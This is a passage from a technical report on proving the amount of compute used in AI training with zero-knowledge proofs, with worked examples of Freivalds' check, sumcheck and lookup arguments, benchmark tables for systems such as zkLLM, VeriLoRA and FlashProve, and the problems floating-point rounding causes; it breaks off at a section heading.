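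Hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, and this widens the gap. An Nvidia A100 chip peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If declared 16-bit work takes up half the available time, the chip could do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have done 16-bit operations over the whole period. In the H100 example, doubling the speed of the hidden work would raise the unexplained capacity to about 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

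Compute accounting also requires the verifier to know that the proven work was harmless, because the multiplications in a forbidden training run earn winning tickets as readily as any others. One solution is for the verifier to choose the matrices. In one of the tests in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a chip random matrices to multiply and time the reply, which tends to come late if the chip is busy with something else. They describe the results as rough indicators of use, not proofs. The multiplications are useless to the operator, so filling all of a data centre's spare time with them would waste a lot of electricity.

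## How is a training step proved in zero knowledge?

A proof system represents a training step as a long list of equations. The developer commits to its weights and data, then proves that the numbers it computed satisfy every equation. Most of the equations describe matrix products, and checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing one.

### From a training step to equations

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, built an early proof system for training neural networks. Their prover is an AI company and their verifier a government agency. The two agree beforehand on the network's structure, the training algorithm, the learning rate and the number of steps, while the company keeps its data and weights secret. In outline, a step goes like this:

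1. The company commits to the current weights and the batch of training examples.
2. It runs the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and keeps the intermediate values.
3. It commits to the gradients, the new weights and any intermediate values that the proof needs.
4. It proves that all these values satisfy the equations for the step.
5. It starts the next step from the same commitment to the new weights.

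The equations use a finite field, typically the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. If p is 97, then 60 + 50 = 13, and −1 is the same number as 96. Real systems use primes of 31 to about 256 bits.

Weights have fractional parts, so the prover multiplies them by a power of two and rounds. With a factor of 2^16, a weight of 0.75 becomes 49,152. The product of two scaled numbers contains the factor twice, so the prover has to divide it by 2^16 and prove that the division was correct. The floating-point numbers that AI chips use fit this scheme badly, because the chip rounds after each operation.

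### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for matrix products in 1979. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2). It multiplies B by r, then A by the result:

B × r = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A × (17, 23) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

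It also multiplies C by r:

C × r = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The results match. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, C × r would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. The check can still miss the error if the choice of r is unlucky. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) whether the last entry is 50 or 51, because the second column of C is multiplied by zero.

If the verifier draws the entries of r from a field with p elements, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. For p = 2,130,706,433, a prime that some recent systems use, that is about one in two billion. The verifier must draw r after the prover has fixed C, since a prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any values in the second column of C.

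Computing A × (B × r) for two n × n matrices A and B takes 2n² multiplications, as the company ARPA Network explains on its blog, and computing C × r takes another n². Computing A × B in full the standard way takes n³. When n is 10,000, the check needs 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

This isn't enough for a secret training run, because the verifier has to read all three matrices, one of which contains the weights.

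### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol removes the need to read the matrices. It begins by turning each matrix into a polynomial. If rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, these polynomials give the entries of the matrices above, with x as the row and y as the column:

- A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

For example, A(1, 0) = 3, the first entry in the second row. The polynomials also have values at points outside the matrix, such as A(2, 4) = 9. Larger matrices need more variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers.

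If A × B = C, then for every x and y:

C(x, y) = A(x, 0) × B(0, y) + A(x, 1) × B(1, y)

The verifier tests this at a random point:

1. The verifier picks x = 2 and y = 3. The prover answers that C(2, 3) = 100, so the two products on the right should add up to 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(w) = A(2, w) × B(w, 3) = 40 + 18w + 2w². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks w = 4 and calculates that g(4) = 144.
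4. The prover reveals that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the prover has changed the 50 to 51. C(2, 3) becomes 106, and the values of the true g no longer add up to that total. The prover could instead send 43 + 18w + 2w², whose values at w = 0 and w = 1 do add up to 43 + 63 = 106. But at w = 4 this false polynomial gives 147, while A and B still give 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/p.

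The verifier can check that 9 and 16 are the right values without needing the matrices, because the prover used a polynomial commitment. It commits the prover to a whole polynomial and lets the prover reveal the polynomial's value at one point, along with a short proof that the value is correct.

Proving a sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, and each round halves the number of terms left. If the first matrix has 16,384 columns to pair with the 16,384 rows of the second, the proof takes 14 rounds, with one short polynomial in each.

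According to *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), the prover must not be able to predict a random choice when it commits to the message that the choice will test. The prover can avoid a live exchange with the verifier by deriving these choices from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which makes the proof a single file. A dishonest prover can then try many messages in private until one produces a favorable hash, so the chance of error has to be much smaller than one in two billion.

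Plain sumcheck isn't zero-knowledge. In the example, the verifier learns that A(2, 4) = 9. This is an equation in the four secret entries of A, and four such equations would usually reveal them all. *zkComposer* (2026) identifies two leaks when a system uses sumcheck across a network's layers: the polynomials sent in each round, and the values revealed at the end of each layer. Zero-knowledge versions mask both with random numbers. Some zkML systems skip this step despite the name. For example, the prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds no masking, and the paper doesn't claim that it is zero-knowledge.

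### Working back through the layers

In a neural network, A could hold a layer's weights and B the activations that the previous layer produced. The developer has committed to A, but committing to every set of activations would take a lot of computation. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, avoids much of this work. It proves the claim that B(4, 3) = 16 with another sumcheck, about the layer that computed B. That sumcheck ends in a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the input data, which the developer has committed to.

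Each layer slightly increases the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. In *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, Kim (2026) proves a bound on this increase for circuits made of a few simple operations. A layer that reads 2^s values, with round polynomials of degree d, adds at most (2sd + 1) divided by the field size. For a thousand layers that each read 2^30 values, with d = 4, the total bound is about 241,000 divided by the field size.

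In the field with 2.1 billion elements, that bound is about one in 9,000, which is far too high. Kim therefore keeps the arithmetic in the small field, where it is fast, and draws the random choices from a larger field with p^4 elements. The bound for the same thousand layers is then about one in 10^32.

### Functions that aren't multiplication

Between the matrix products, a network applies non-linear functions. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This is awkward in a finite field, where −1 equals p − 1 and there is no built-in meaning of "less than zero".

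Sun and colleagues have the prover split each number into bits, including a sign bit that is 1 for negative numbers. Every bit b must satisfy b × (b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. ReLU then becomes a multiplication:

output = (1 − sign bit) × input

The backward pass uses the same sign bit, because ReLU lets the gradient through where the input was positive and blocks it where the input was negative.

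Exponentials and square roots would take too many equations to express directly, so provers use lookup tables. A public table lists every allowed input with its correct output, and the prover uses a lookup argument to show that each input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing the pairs.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use a lookup argument based on fractions. Suppose the table contains the numbers 1 to 5, each standing for an input-output pair, and the prover used 2, 2 and 5. The prover commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs. The verifier picks a random β, and the prover shows that

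1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5)

The left side has one fraction for each value used, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by that entry's count. If the prover had used a 6, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(β + 6), and the two sides would differ at all but a few values of β, whatever counts the prover chose.

A lookup table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows. One for 32-bit inputs would have 4.3 billion, so designers split large numbers into digits and look up each digit separately.

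### The backward pass and the update

A layer's forward pass is one matrix product:

outputs = weights × inputs

The backward pass starts with the gradient for the outputs, which shows how the error would change if each output moved a little. It needs two more products:

gradient for inputs = weightsᵀ × gradient for outputs

gradient for weights = gradient for outputs × inputsᵀ

(The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.) The developer uses the first result to calculate the previous layer's gradients and the second to work out how to change this layer's weights. Each product takes as many operations as the forward one, so the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The first layer is an exception. It needs only the second product, because training doesn't require a gradient for the training data.

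A proof system can check all three products with sumcheck. Swapping a matrix's rows and columns only swaps x and y in its polynomial, so one commitment to the weights works for both the forward and backward passes. This also stops a developer from using different weights in the two passes.

The update is simpler to prove. Sun and colleagues use Pedersen commitments. Multiplying the commitments to two lists of numbers gives a commitment to the sum of the lists, so apart from rounding, a verifier could check the basic update rule using only the commitments to the old weights, the gradient and the new weights.

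Most large models are trained with a more complicated rule, such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. The developer must commit to these averages too and pass them on to the next step. The proof must also cover the choice of training examples, or the developer could leave out part of its declared dataset. In Akgül, Borg and colleagues' *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the prover shows that it drew each batch from the committed data by an agreed method, and can do so without revealing which examples it drew.

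### Joining the steps into one certificate

A run of a million steps would produce a million proofs, but with recursion the verifier only needs to check the last one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a developer can prove that it checked a proof. The proof for step 2 covers the arithmetic of step 2 and the validity of the proof for step 1. The proof for step 3 covers the arithmetic of step 3 and the validity of the proof for step 2, and so on, so the last proof covers the whole run.

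In Kaizen, a system from Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues' *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the prover creates a GKR-style proof for each step of gradient descent and combines it with the proof of all the earlier steps. After every step, the prover has a commitment to the current model and one short proof that covers the training so far. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many steps to run.

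Keeping the recursion efficient is difficult because the prover must also write the verifier's work as equations and prove them. Checking polynomial commitments would make up much of that work, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues use commitments that the prover can merge and check together. For a network with ten million parameters, the final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes the verifier about a tenth of a second to check, regardless of the number of training steps.

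Folding goes further by postponing most of the checking until the end. Suppose a developer has committed to two lists of numbers, u and v, and claims that each list adds up to zero. The verifier picks a random number ρ, and the developer proves only that u + ρv adds up to zero. If either original claim is false, the combined claim can be true for at most one value of ρ. The developer can fold a third claim into the result, then a fourth, and prove only the final one. Training steps also involve multiplication, which produces extra terms that the developer must include in the combined claim. *ZKTorch* (2025) uses a related method, called accumulation, to combine the many small proofs it creates when a model answers a query.

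Training steps have to run in order, but once the developer has committed to the weights after every step, different machines can prove different steps at the same time. *Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines* (2025), a Stanford lecture by Guibas, the maker of a zkVM (a virtual machine that proves it ran a program correctly), describes splitting a long computation into pieces, proving each one separately, and combining the proofs in a tree until one is left.

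With all of these methods, the developer still has to prove every step, so the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of steps, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out.

### Carrying a FLOP counter

The chain can also carry the running FLOP total that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. The sizes of the matrices in each step determine how much it adds to the total, since multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn FLOP. If a layer has a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix and processes 4,096 tokens, the forward product takes 2.2 trillion FLOP, and the backward pass brings this to 6.6 trillion. The running total includes the declared training but not the computation used to produce the proof.

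A counter is most useful when the batch size or text length varies, or when the developer wants to keep the architecture secret. The systems above have similar mechanisms, but they don't count FLOP. Akgül and colleagues commit to counters that enforce quotas on the use of training data, and the zkVM that Guibas describes carries a clock from one instruction to the next.

The counter must also be large enough to hold the total. In a field with 2.1 billion elements, a developer could keep training until the counter wrapped around to zero, then continue as if the run had just begun. Even a 64-bit number can only count to about 1.8 × 10^19, far below 10^25. A safe design could split the total into three 30-bit digits and prove after every step that each digit is within its range.

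### What the guarantee rests on

Liao and colleagues distinguish a proof, which is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from an argument, which is secure only if the prover can't solve certain hard problems. Sumcheck alone is a proof, but a system that combines it with short commitments is an argument, because the commitments are secure only if the prover can't solve such problems.

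A Pedersen commitment to a number s has the form g^s × h^r, where r is random and g and h are public points on an elliptic curve. If the developer knew the number k for which h = g^k, it could add k to s and subtract 1 from r without changing the commitment, and so claim to have committed to a different number. Finding k is the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers can't feasibly solve but a large enough quantum computer could. Even then, the commitment would still hide s, so the developer's weights would stay secret.

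Another common type, the KZG commitment, needs public parameters generated from a secret number. Anyone who keeps the secret may be able to forge proofs, so the parameters have to come from a ceremony that both sides trust. That could be hard to arrange between rival governments. The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* generates its own parameters, which is fine for measuring overhead but not for security, according to the paper.

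Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

Hash-based commitments use Merkle trees instead of elliptic curves, and their security depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same hash. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes them as plausibly safe against quantum computers. It also notes that the choice of commitment is largely independent of the rest of the proof, so a developer could often replace a broken commitment scheme and keep using sumcheck.

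### Circuits that check too little

The equations for a computation make up its circuit. If the circuit's designer forgets one, a dishonest prover can exploit the gap, however strong the cryptography is. Kim notes that the proof then establishes less than the designer intended but still passes verification every time.

Division, which the prover needs for rescaling, is a typical example. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2, the prover gives a quotient q and a remainder r that satisfy

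17 = 5q + r

The circuit must also check that r is between 0 and 4. Otherwise the prover could claim that the quotient is 1,000 and the remainder is −4,983. The quotient needs a range check too. If p is 97, then q = 81 and r = 0 satisfy the equation, because 5 × 81 = 405, which wraps around to 17. A developer who found a missing check like this in a training circuit could replace intermediate values with numbers of its choice and still produce a valid proof.

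Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that attackers have used gaps in deployed circuits to forge transactions. Guibas calls zkVMs "very prone to bugs" that affect soundness and says many operators add other protections, such as accepting proofs only from approved provers.

Designers also have a reason to remove checks, because every check makes the proof slower. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes only checks that follow from the rest of the circuit. On average, it cut a quarter of the constraints from circuits for running neural networks. Removing checks by hand is risky. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y are both between 0 and 10. The designer can safely delete either range check, because it follows from the other and the equation. But if the designer deletes both,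 x can be 1,000 and y can be −990.

Formal verification is a more thorough remedy, in which researchers write the security argument in a language that a program such as Lean or Isabelle can check line by line. Kim's survey of this work includes machine-checked proofs that sumcheck and GKR are sound. It also includes a library of circuits for verifying digital signatures, with a proof for each circuit that it enforces the intended checks. Kim's own results cover updates to a type of Merkle tree.

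A training circuit would need a similar proof for its matrix products, lookups, weight updates and FLOP counter. Someone would also have to specify exactly what the circuit must enforce, including the rule for counting FLOP. Even a formally verified circuit would fail to count an operation that this rule mistakenly omitted.

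## How large a training run can be proved today?

No published system has proved the training of a large language model from scratch. The largest training computations with published proofs are fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Proofs of inference, which means running a finished model, are much more advanced. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype that proves inference for a 400-billion-parameter model at roughly 70 to 95 times the cost of running it.

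### From logistic regression to language models

In 2023, Garg and colleagues designed a protocol for proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practical protocols handled only very simple models such as logistic regression, which is little more than one weighted sum. Sun and colleagues' zkDL reached neural networks with about ten million parameters. Kaizen, the 2024 system that chains its proofs into one, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that pace, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

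Also in 2024, a system called zkLLM applied these techniques to large language models, but it proves only the forward pass. For a 13-billion-parameter model, an Nvidia A100 chip takes 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes about 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP, which the same chip could perform in under half a second at 40% utilisation, so the proof takes about 2,000 times as long as the pass. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also puts the overhead in the thousands, based on work from 2024.

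Xia, Xu and Wang compiled most of the results below in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The systems use different number formats, input lengths and security levels, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One forward pass, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 1 A100 | 803 s |
| DeepProve | A whole generated reply | 124 million | CPU server | 0.34–0.47 s per token |
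| Attestable | Inference | 31 billion | 1 H100 | 0.019 s per token |
| FlashProve | Inference, up to 1,024 tokens | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 1 H100 | 0.009 s per token |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 1 A100 | 122–249 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 2–4 GPUs | 17–31 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations of a forward pass, 512 tokens | 13 billion | 1 A100 | 131 s |

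Attestable's figure is the least certain. It comes from the vendor's blog post, and the vendor labels the software "alpha". According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, as of 12 August 2026 outsiders couldn't rerun the test and the vendor hadn't said which proof system it used.

### Proofs of fine-tuning

Both fine-tuning systems in the table use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, the two thin matrices have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Freezing the large matrix makes the proof easier because the developer can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment at every step.

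For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Committing to the frozen weights takes another 156 to 554 seconds. Proving 1,000 steps for the largest model would take about three days on one A100.

That is practical for a small fine-tuning job, but such a job uses far less compute than compute thresholds specify. If a step takes a quarter of a second without a proof, an A100 can perform only about 8 × 10^13 FLOP in it, even at peak speed. A thousand such steps come to less than 10^17 FLOP, under a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold.

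The Verifiable Fine-Tuning system built by Akgül and colleagues is faster, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. It also combines the step proofs into a certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under a fifth of a second. The certificate covers the path from a public starting model to the fine-tuned one. The approximations that reduce the computation needed for the proof raise perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 2–3%. Xia, Xu and Wang list the model's size as not reported, so we can't calculate the overhead or compare it with VeriLoRA's.

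### Where the time and memory go

Matrix multiplication uses most of the compute in training, but it isn't always what makes a proof slow. Multiplying a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix by the activations for 4,096 tokens takes 1.1 trillion multiplications, but the three matrices have only about 400 million entries, and the sumcheck prover's work grows with the number of entries. The prover still has to redo the multiplication in finite-field arithmetic and handle all the intermediate values the network produces.

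Those values take up a lot of memory. For a model with seven billion parameters, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory over one step, roughly 200 times the size of the model's 16-bit weights. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover works on one layer at a time. In tests by Xia, Xu and Wang, a 13-billion-parameter fine-tuning job ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on an 80-gigabyte one.

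In measurements of six provers, the part of proving that took the most work depended on the proof system and the length of the input. For LoRA fine-tuning, the work of opening the commitments to the frozen weights stayed almost constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. Longer inputs therefore needed less opening work per token.

Commitments can be very slow on ordinary processors. One hash-based scheme took 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU to commit to a polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove a claim about it. At that rate, 400 billion weights would take eight days.

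Better hardware should help, but it's hard to say how much. Speeding up one part of a prover often just makes another part the bottleneck. Of 20 specialised accelerators that Xia, Xu and Wang reviewed, only three had been tested on any machine learning task, and all three tests used convolutional networks, an older design mostly for images. Until very recently, provers didn't use a GPU's dedicated matrix-multiplication units, the parts that make AI fast.

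### FlashProve

FlashProve is a research prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) illustrates the need for it with a customer who pays for one model and can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper one. Developers could also use such proofs to detect insiders tampering with their models, as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out.

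The company first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, it then proves that the committed model generated the reply, without revealing anything about the weights. The system relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says makes it secure against quantum computers.

Anthropic tested it on the public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes its speed to three design choices:

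- The prover's work depends on the 17 billion parameters that are active for each token, not on all 400 billion.
- It proves requests in batches after the model has finished replying, so it can process all the tokens together instead of one after another.
- It loads the weights from the host computer's memory as it needs them, so one 80-gigabyte GPU is enough.

On one H100 with 24 CPU cores, FlashProve handles 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, or 17 tokens per second for a single request. Batches of 64 reach 123 tokens per second but are unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 18.8 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one thread.

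FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which ran on eight H100s with 8-bit numbers. The ratio rose to 94 at the heaviest load tested. The same kind of estimate that puts zkLLM's overhead at 2,000 times puts FlashProve's at a little over 100, so the overhead of proving inference has fallen nearly twentyfold since 2024, after allowing for the faster chip.

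Each FlashProve request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or under 800 words of English, including the prompt. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and it wrote one of the two verifiers in Lean. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand.

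The prover itself has not been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't cause a correct verifier to accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

### What carries over to training

FlashProve can prove what a finished model did, but not how much compute was used to train it. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes limits on training FLOP as "arguably more technically demanding" to verify than a rule that chips may only run approved models.

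Much of FlashProve's method would still be useful for training, because the backward pass also consists mostly of matrix products. Training also suits batched proofs, because all the text is available at the start.

Full training changes every weight at every step, so the developer would need a new commitment each time. For a frontier run, these commitments would add relatively little to the total proving time. Committing takes longer than proving for small steps like VeriLoRA's, but a frontier training step is much larger and might cover 16 million tokens. At 110 tokens per second, proving the forward pass alone would take one H100 about 40 hours, compared with 39 minutes for a commitment. Training would also need commitments to the optimizer's running averages, and more precise numbers, but even a tenfold increase in commitment time would be small next to the rest of the proof.

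A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so most single updates would be too small to change a 4-bit weight. Developers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights during training, and proofs take longer when numbers have more bits. A training prover would also have to handle texts longer than 1,024 tokens.

A FlashProve proof for a full 1,024-token request covers about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP, so covering 10^26 FLOP would take 2.9 trillion such proofs. They would fill 54 billion gigabytes, and checking them on a single CPU thread would take nearly two million years. The developer would have to combine them recursively, which would add to its own computation. FlashProve's overhead figures don't include this step.

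The part of training best suited to today's proof systems may be the step in reinforcement learning where the model generates its attempts at a task. This is inference, so a developer could in principle prove it with a system like FlashProve. The 1,024-token cap rules out most of it for now, because attempts at hard tasks are often much longer.

### A cheaper proof that leaves out the training

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves only a committed model's score on text that an auditor picks, which avoids the computation needed to prove every training step. The score is the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Because the auditor picks the text after the commitment, the developer can't tailor the model to the test.

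Liang and colleagues timed proofs of the main operations in a forward pass separately, rather than a complete proof of the pass. With 512 tokens of text, proving these operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the result in under half a second.

Testing only the finished model takes far less time than proving the training run. At 131 seconds per 512 tokens, proving just the forward passes for a trillion training tokens would take one A100 about 8,000 years.

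An auditor could use zkLLMPoT to check that a model improved on an earlier version, or to test whether it memorised a particular document. Although the paper's full title includes "proof of training", the proof leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates, so a regulator couldn't use it to determine which side of a threshold a model is on.

### The 500,000-fold estimate

In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000-fold. zkLLM, which already existed, had an overhead of about 2,000-fold, but such estimates depend heavily on what the proof is compared with.

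On a CPU server, DeepProve takes at least 0.34 seconds per token to prove the output of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. An H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed could process a token in about 0.6 millionths of a second, so the proof takes more than 500,000 times as long. Much of that gap comes from comparing a CPU with a GPU.

The overhead also depends on whether the proof reuses results for earlier tokens. A model generating text normally stores those results and computes only the new token. If a developer instead used zkLLM to prove a new 2,048-token pass for every generated token, the overhead per token would be about 2,000 times higher than for processing a whole text at once, bringing it to around four million-fold. Training doesn't have this problem, because the model processes every token of a text in the same pass.

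The 2026 results show that 500,000-fold is far too high as a general estimate of the overhead for proofs produced on GPUs. The measured overhead is now below 100-fold for inference and about 1,000-fold for fine-tuning. No one has measured it for full training of a large language model. FlashProve suggests that a well-designed training prover could eventually get below 1,000-fold, but the extra precision and recursion that training requires make it unlikely to match FlashProve's 72-fold overhead soon.

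### What a 1,000-fold overhead would mean

An H100 running at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take 70 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. With a 1,000-fold overhead, proving the run would take 70 billion GPU-hours. The same 100,000 chips would need 80 years, even if they could split the work perfectly. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost $140 million and the proof $140 billion.

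The table gives times for other run sizes on the same 100,000 H100s:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Training | Proof at 100-fold overhead | Proof at 1,000-fold | Proof at 500,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 years |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months | 400 years |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years | 4,000 years |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years | 40,000 years |

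Proving every step of a 10^26 FLOP run is thus out of reach even at a 100-fold overhead. (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for an overhead of a few percent by proving only a random sample of the work.)

A smaller run could be fully proved with a large but realistic amount of hardware. Suppose a company used 16,384 H100s, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, for 90 days solely to generate a proof. At a 1,000-fold overhead, it could prove a run of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. At a 100-fold overhead, it could prove a run of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

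Both figures fall within the range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP where Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require approval and monitoring. A complete proof might therefore become affordable for some runs under that treaty long before it does for any run near the European or American thresholds. At the same price per GPU-hour, a 10^22 FLOP run would cost about $14,000 to train and, at a 1,000-fold overhead, $14 million to prove.

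## Can a proof cover the arithmetic that AI chips perform?

A proof can in principle cover a chip's arithmetic bit for bit, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet done this for a full training step of a language model. This is difficult because AI chips round their results, while sumcheck and the other shortcuts that make proofs practical need exact arithmetic. A developer can prove a version of the computation that uses whole numbers, describe the chip's rounding in equations, or prove only that the result is approximately right.

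### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds the significant digits. The 16-bit format FP16 has only ten mantissa bits, so its large numbers are far apart. The two largest are 65,472 and 65,504, and a chip has to round anything between them to one or the other.

This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three FP16 numbers:

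(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. In a finite field, both orders give 1.

Different chips can also give different results for the same calculation. Badash and colleagues multiplied the list (65,504, 1, −65,504, 1) by the list (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), entry by entry, and added the products. The exact answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S returned 0.

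### Why Freivalds' check rejects a correct product

In the earlier example of Freivalds' check, the correct product of A and B was

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Suppose a chip stores the product in FP8, an 8-bit format with three mantissa bits. FP8 numbers between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, and those between 32 and 64 are 4 apart. The chip therefore rounds C to

[[20, 22], [44, 48]]

This is the correct FP8 answer. But with r = (1, 2) as before, the verifier gets

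C × r = (20 + 44, 44 + 96) = (64, 140)

A × (B × r) = (63, 143)

The two don't match, so the verifier rejects an honest prover.

Allowing a small mismatch doesn't solve the problem. The verifier would have to tolerate a difference of 3 to accept this product, but then the forged product in the earlier example, with 51 in place of 50, would also pass, because it was off by only 2. In a real proof, r contains random field elements of up to about two billion. Multiplying a rounding error of 1 by one of them can give any value in the field, so even a small error can cause a large mismatch.

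Another idea is to scale every floating-point number up to an exact integer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, with the larger integers, each operation would take about 121 times as much computation to prove. The exact product would still differ from the chip's rounded one, so the developer would have to prove the rounding separately.

### Proving a fixed-point version

Systems such as zkLLM and VeriLoRA convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are scaled whole numbers, and prove that the converted model was computed correctly. The proof is valid, but it covers a slightly different computation from the one the chip performed.

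This may be good enough for inference. Every request starts from the same committed weights, so discrepancies don't carry over from one request to the next. The converted model usually gives nearly the same answers, and a company could also serve it to customers.

In training, discrepancies carry over from step to step and can grow, so the fixed-point run may end with weights noticeably different from those of the real run. The proof would then certify a model that the company doesn't use, and it wouldn't match any values the company committed to during the real run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore accept fixed-point proofs for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that a specific sequence of chip operations took place.

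A developer could avoid the mismatch by training with integers. H100 and B200 chips can multiply 8-bit integers and add the results as 32-bit integers without rounding the sums, so Freivalds' check would work directly. But as of June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues knew of no frontier model whose initial training had used only 8-bit integers. The industry has been moving towards 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which still require rounding.

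### Writing the rounding rules as equations

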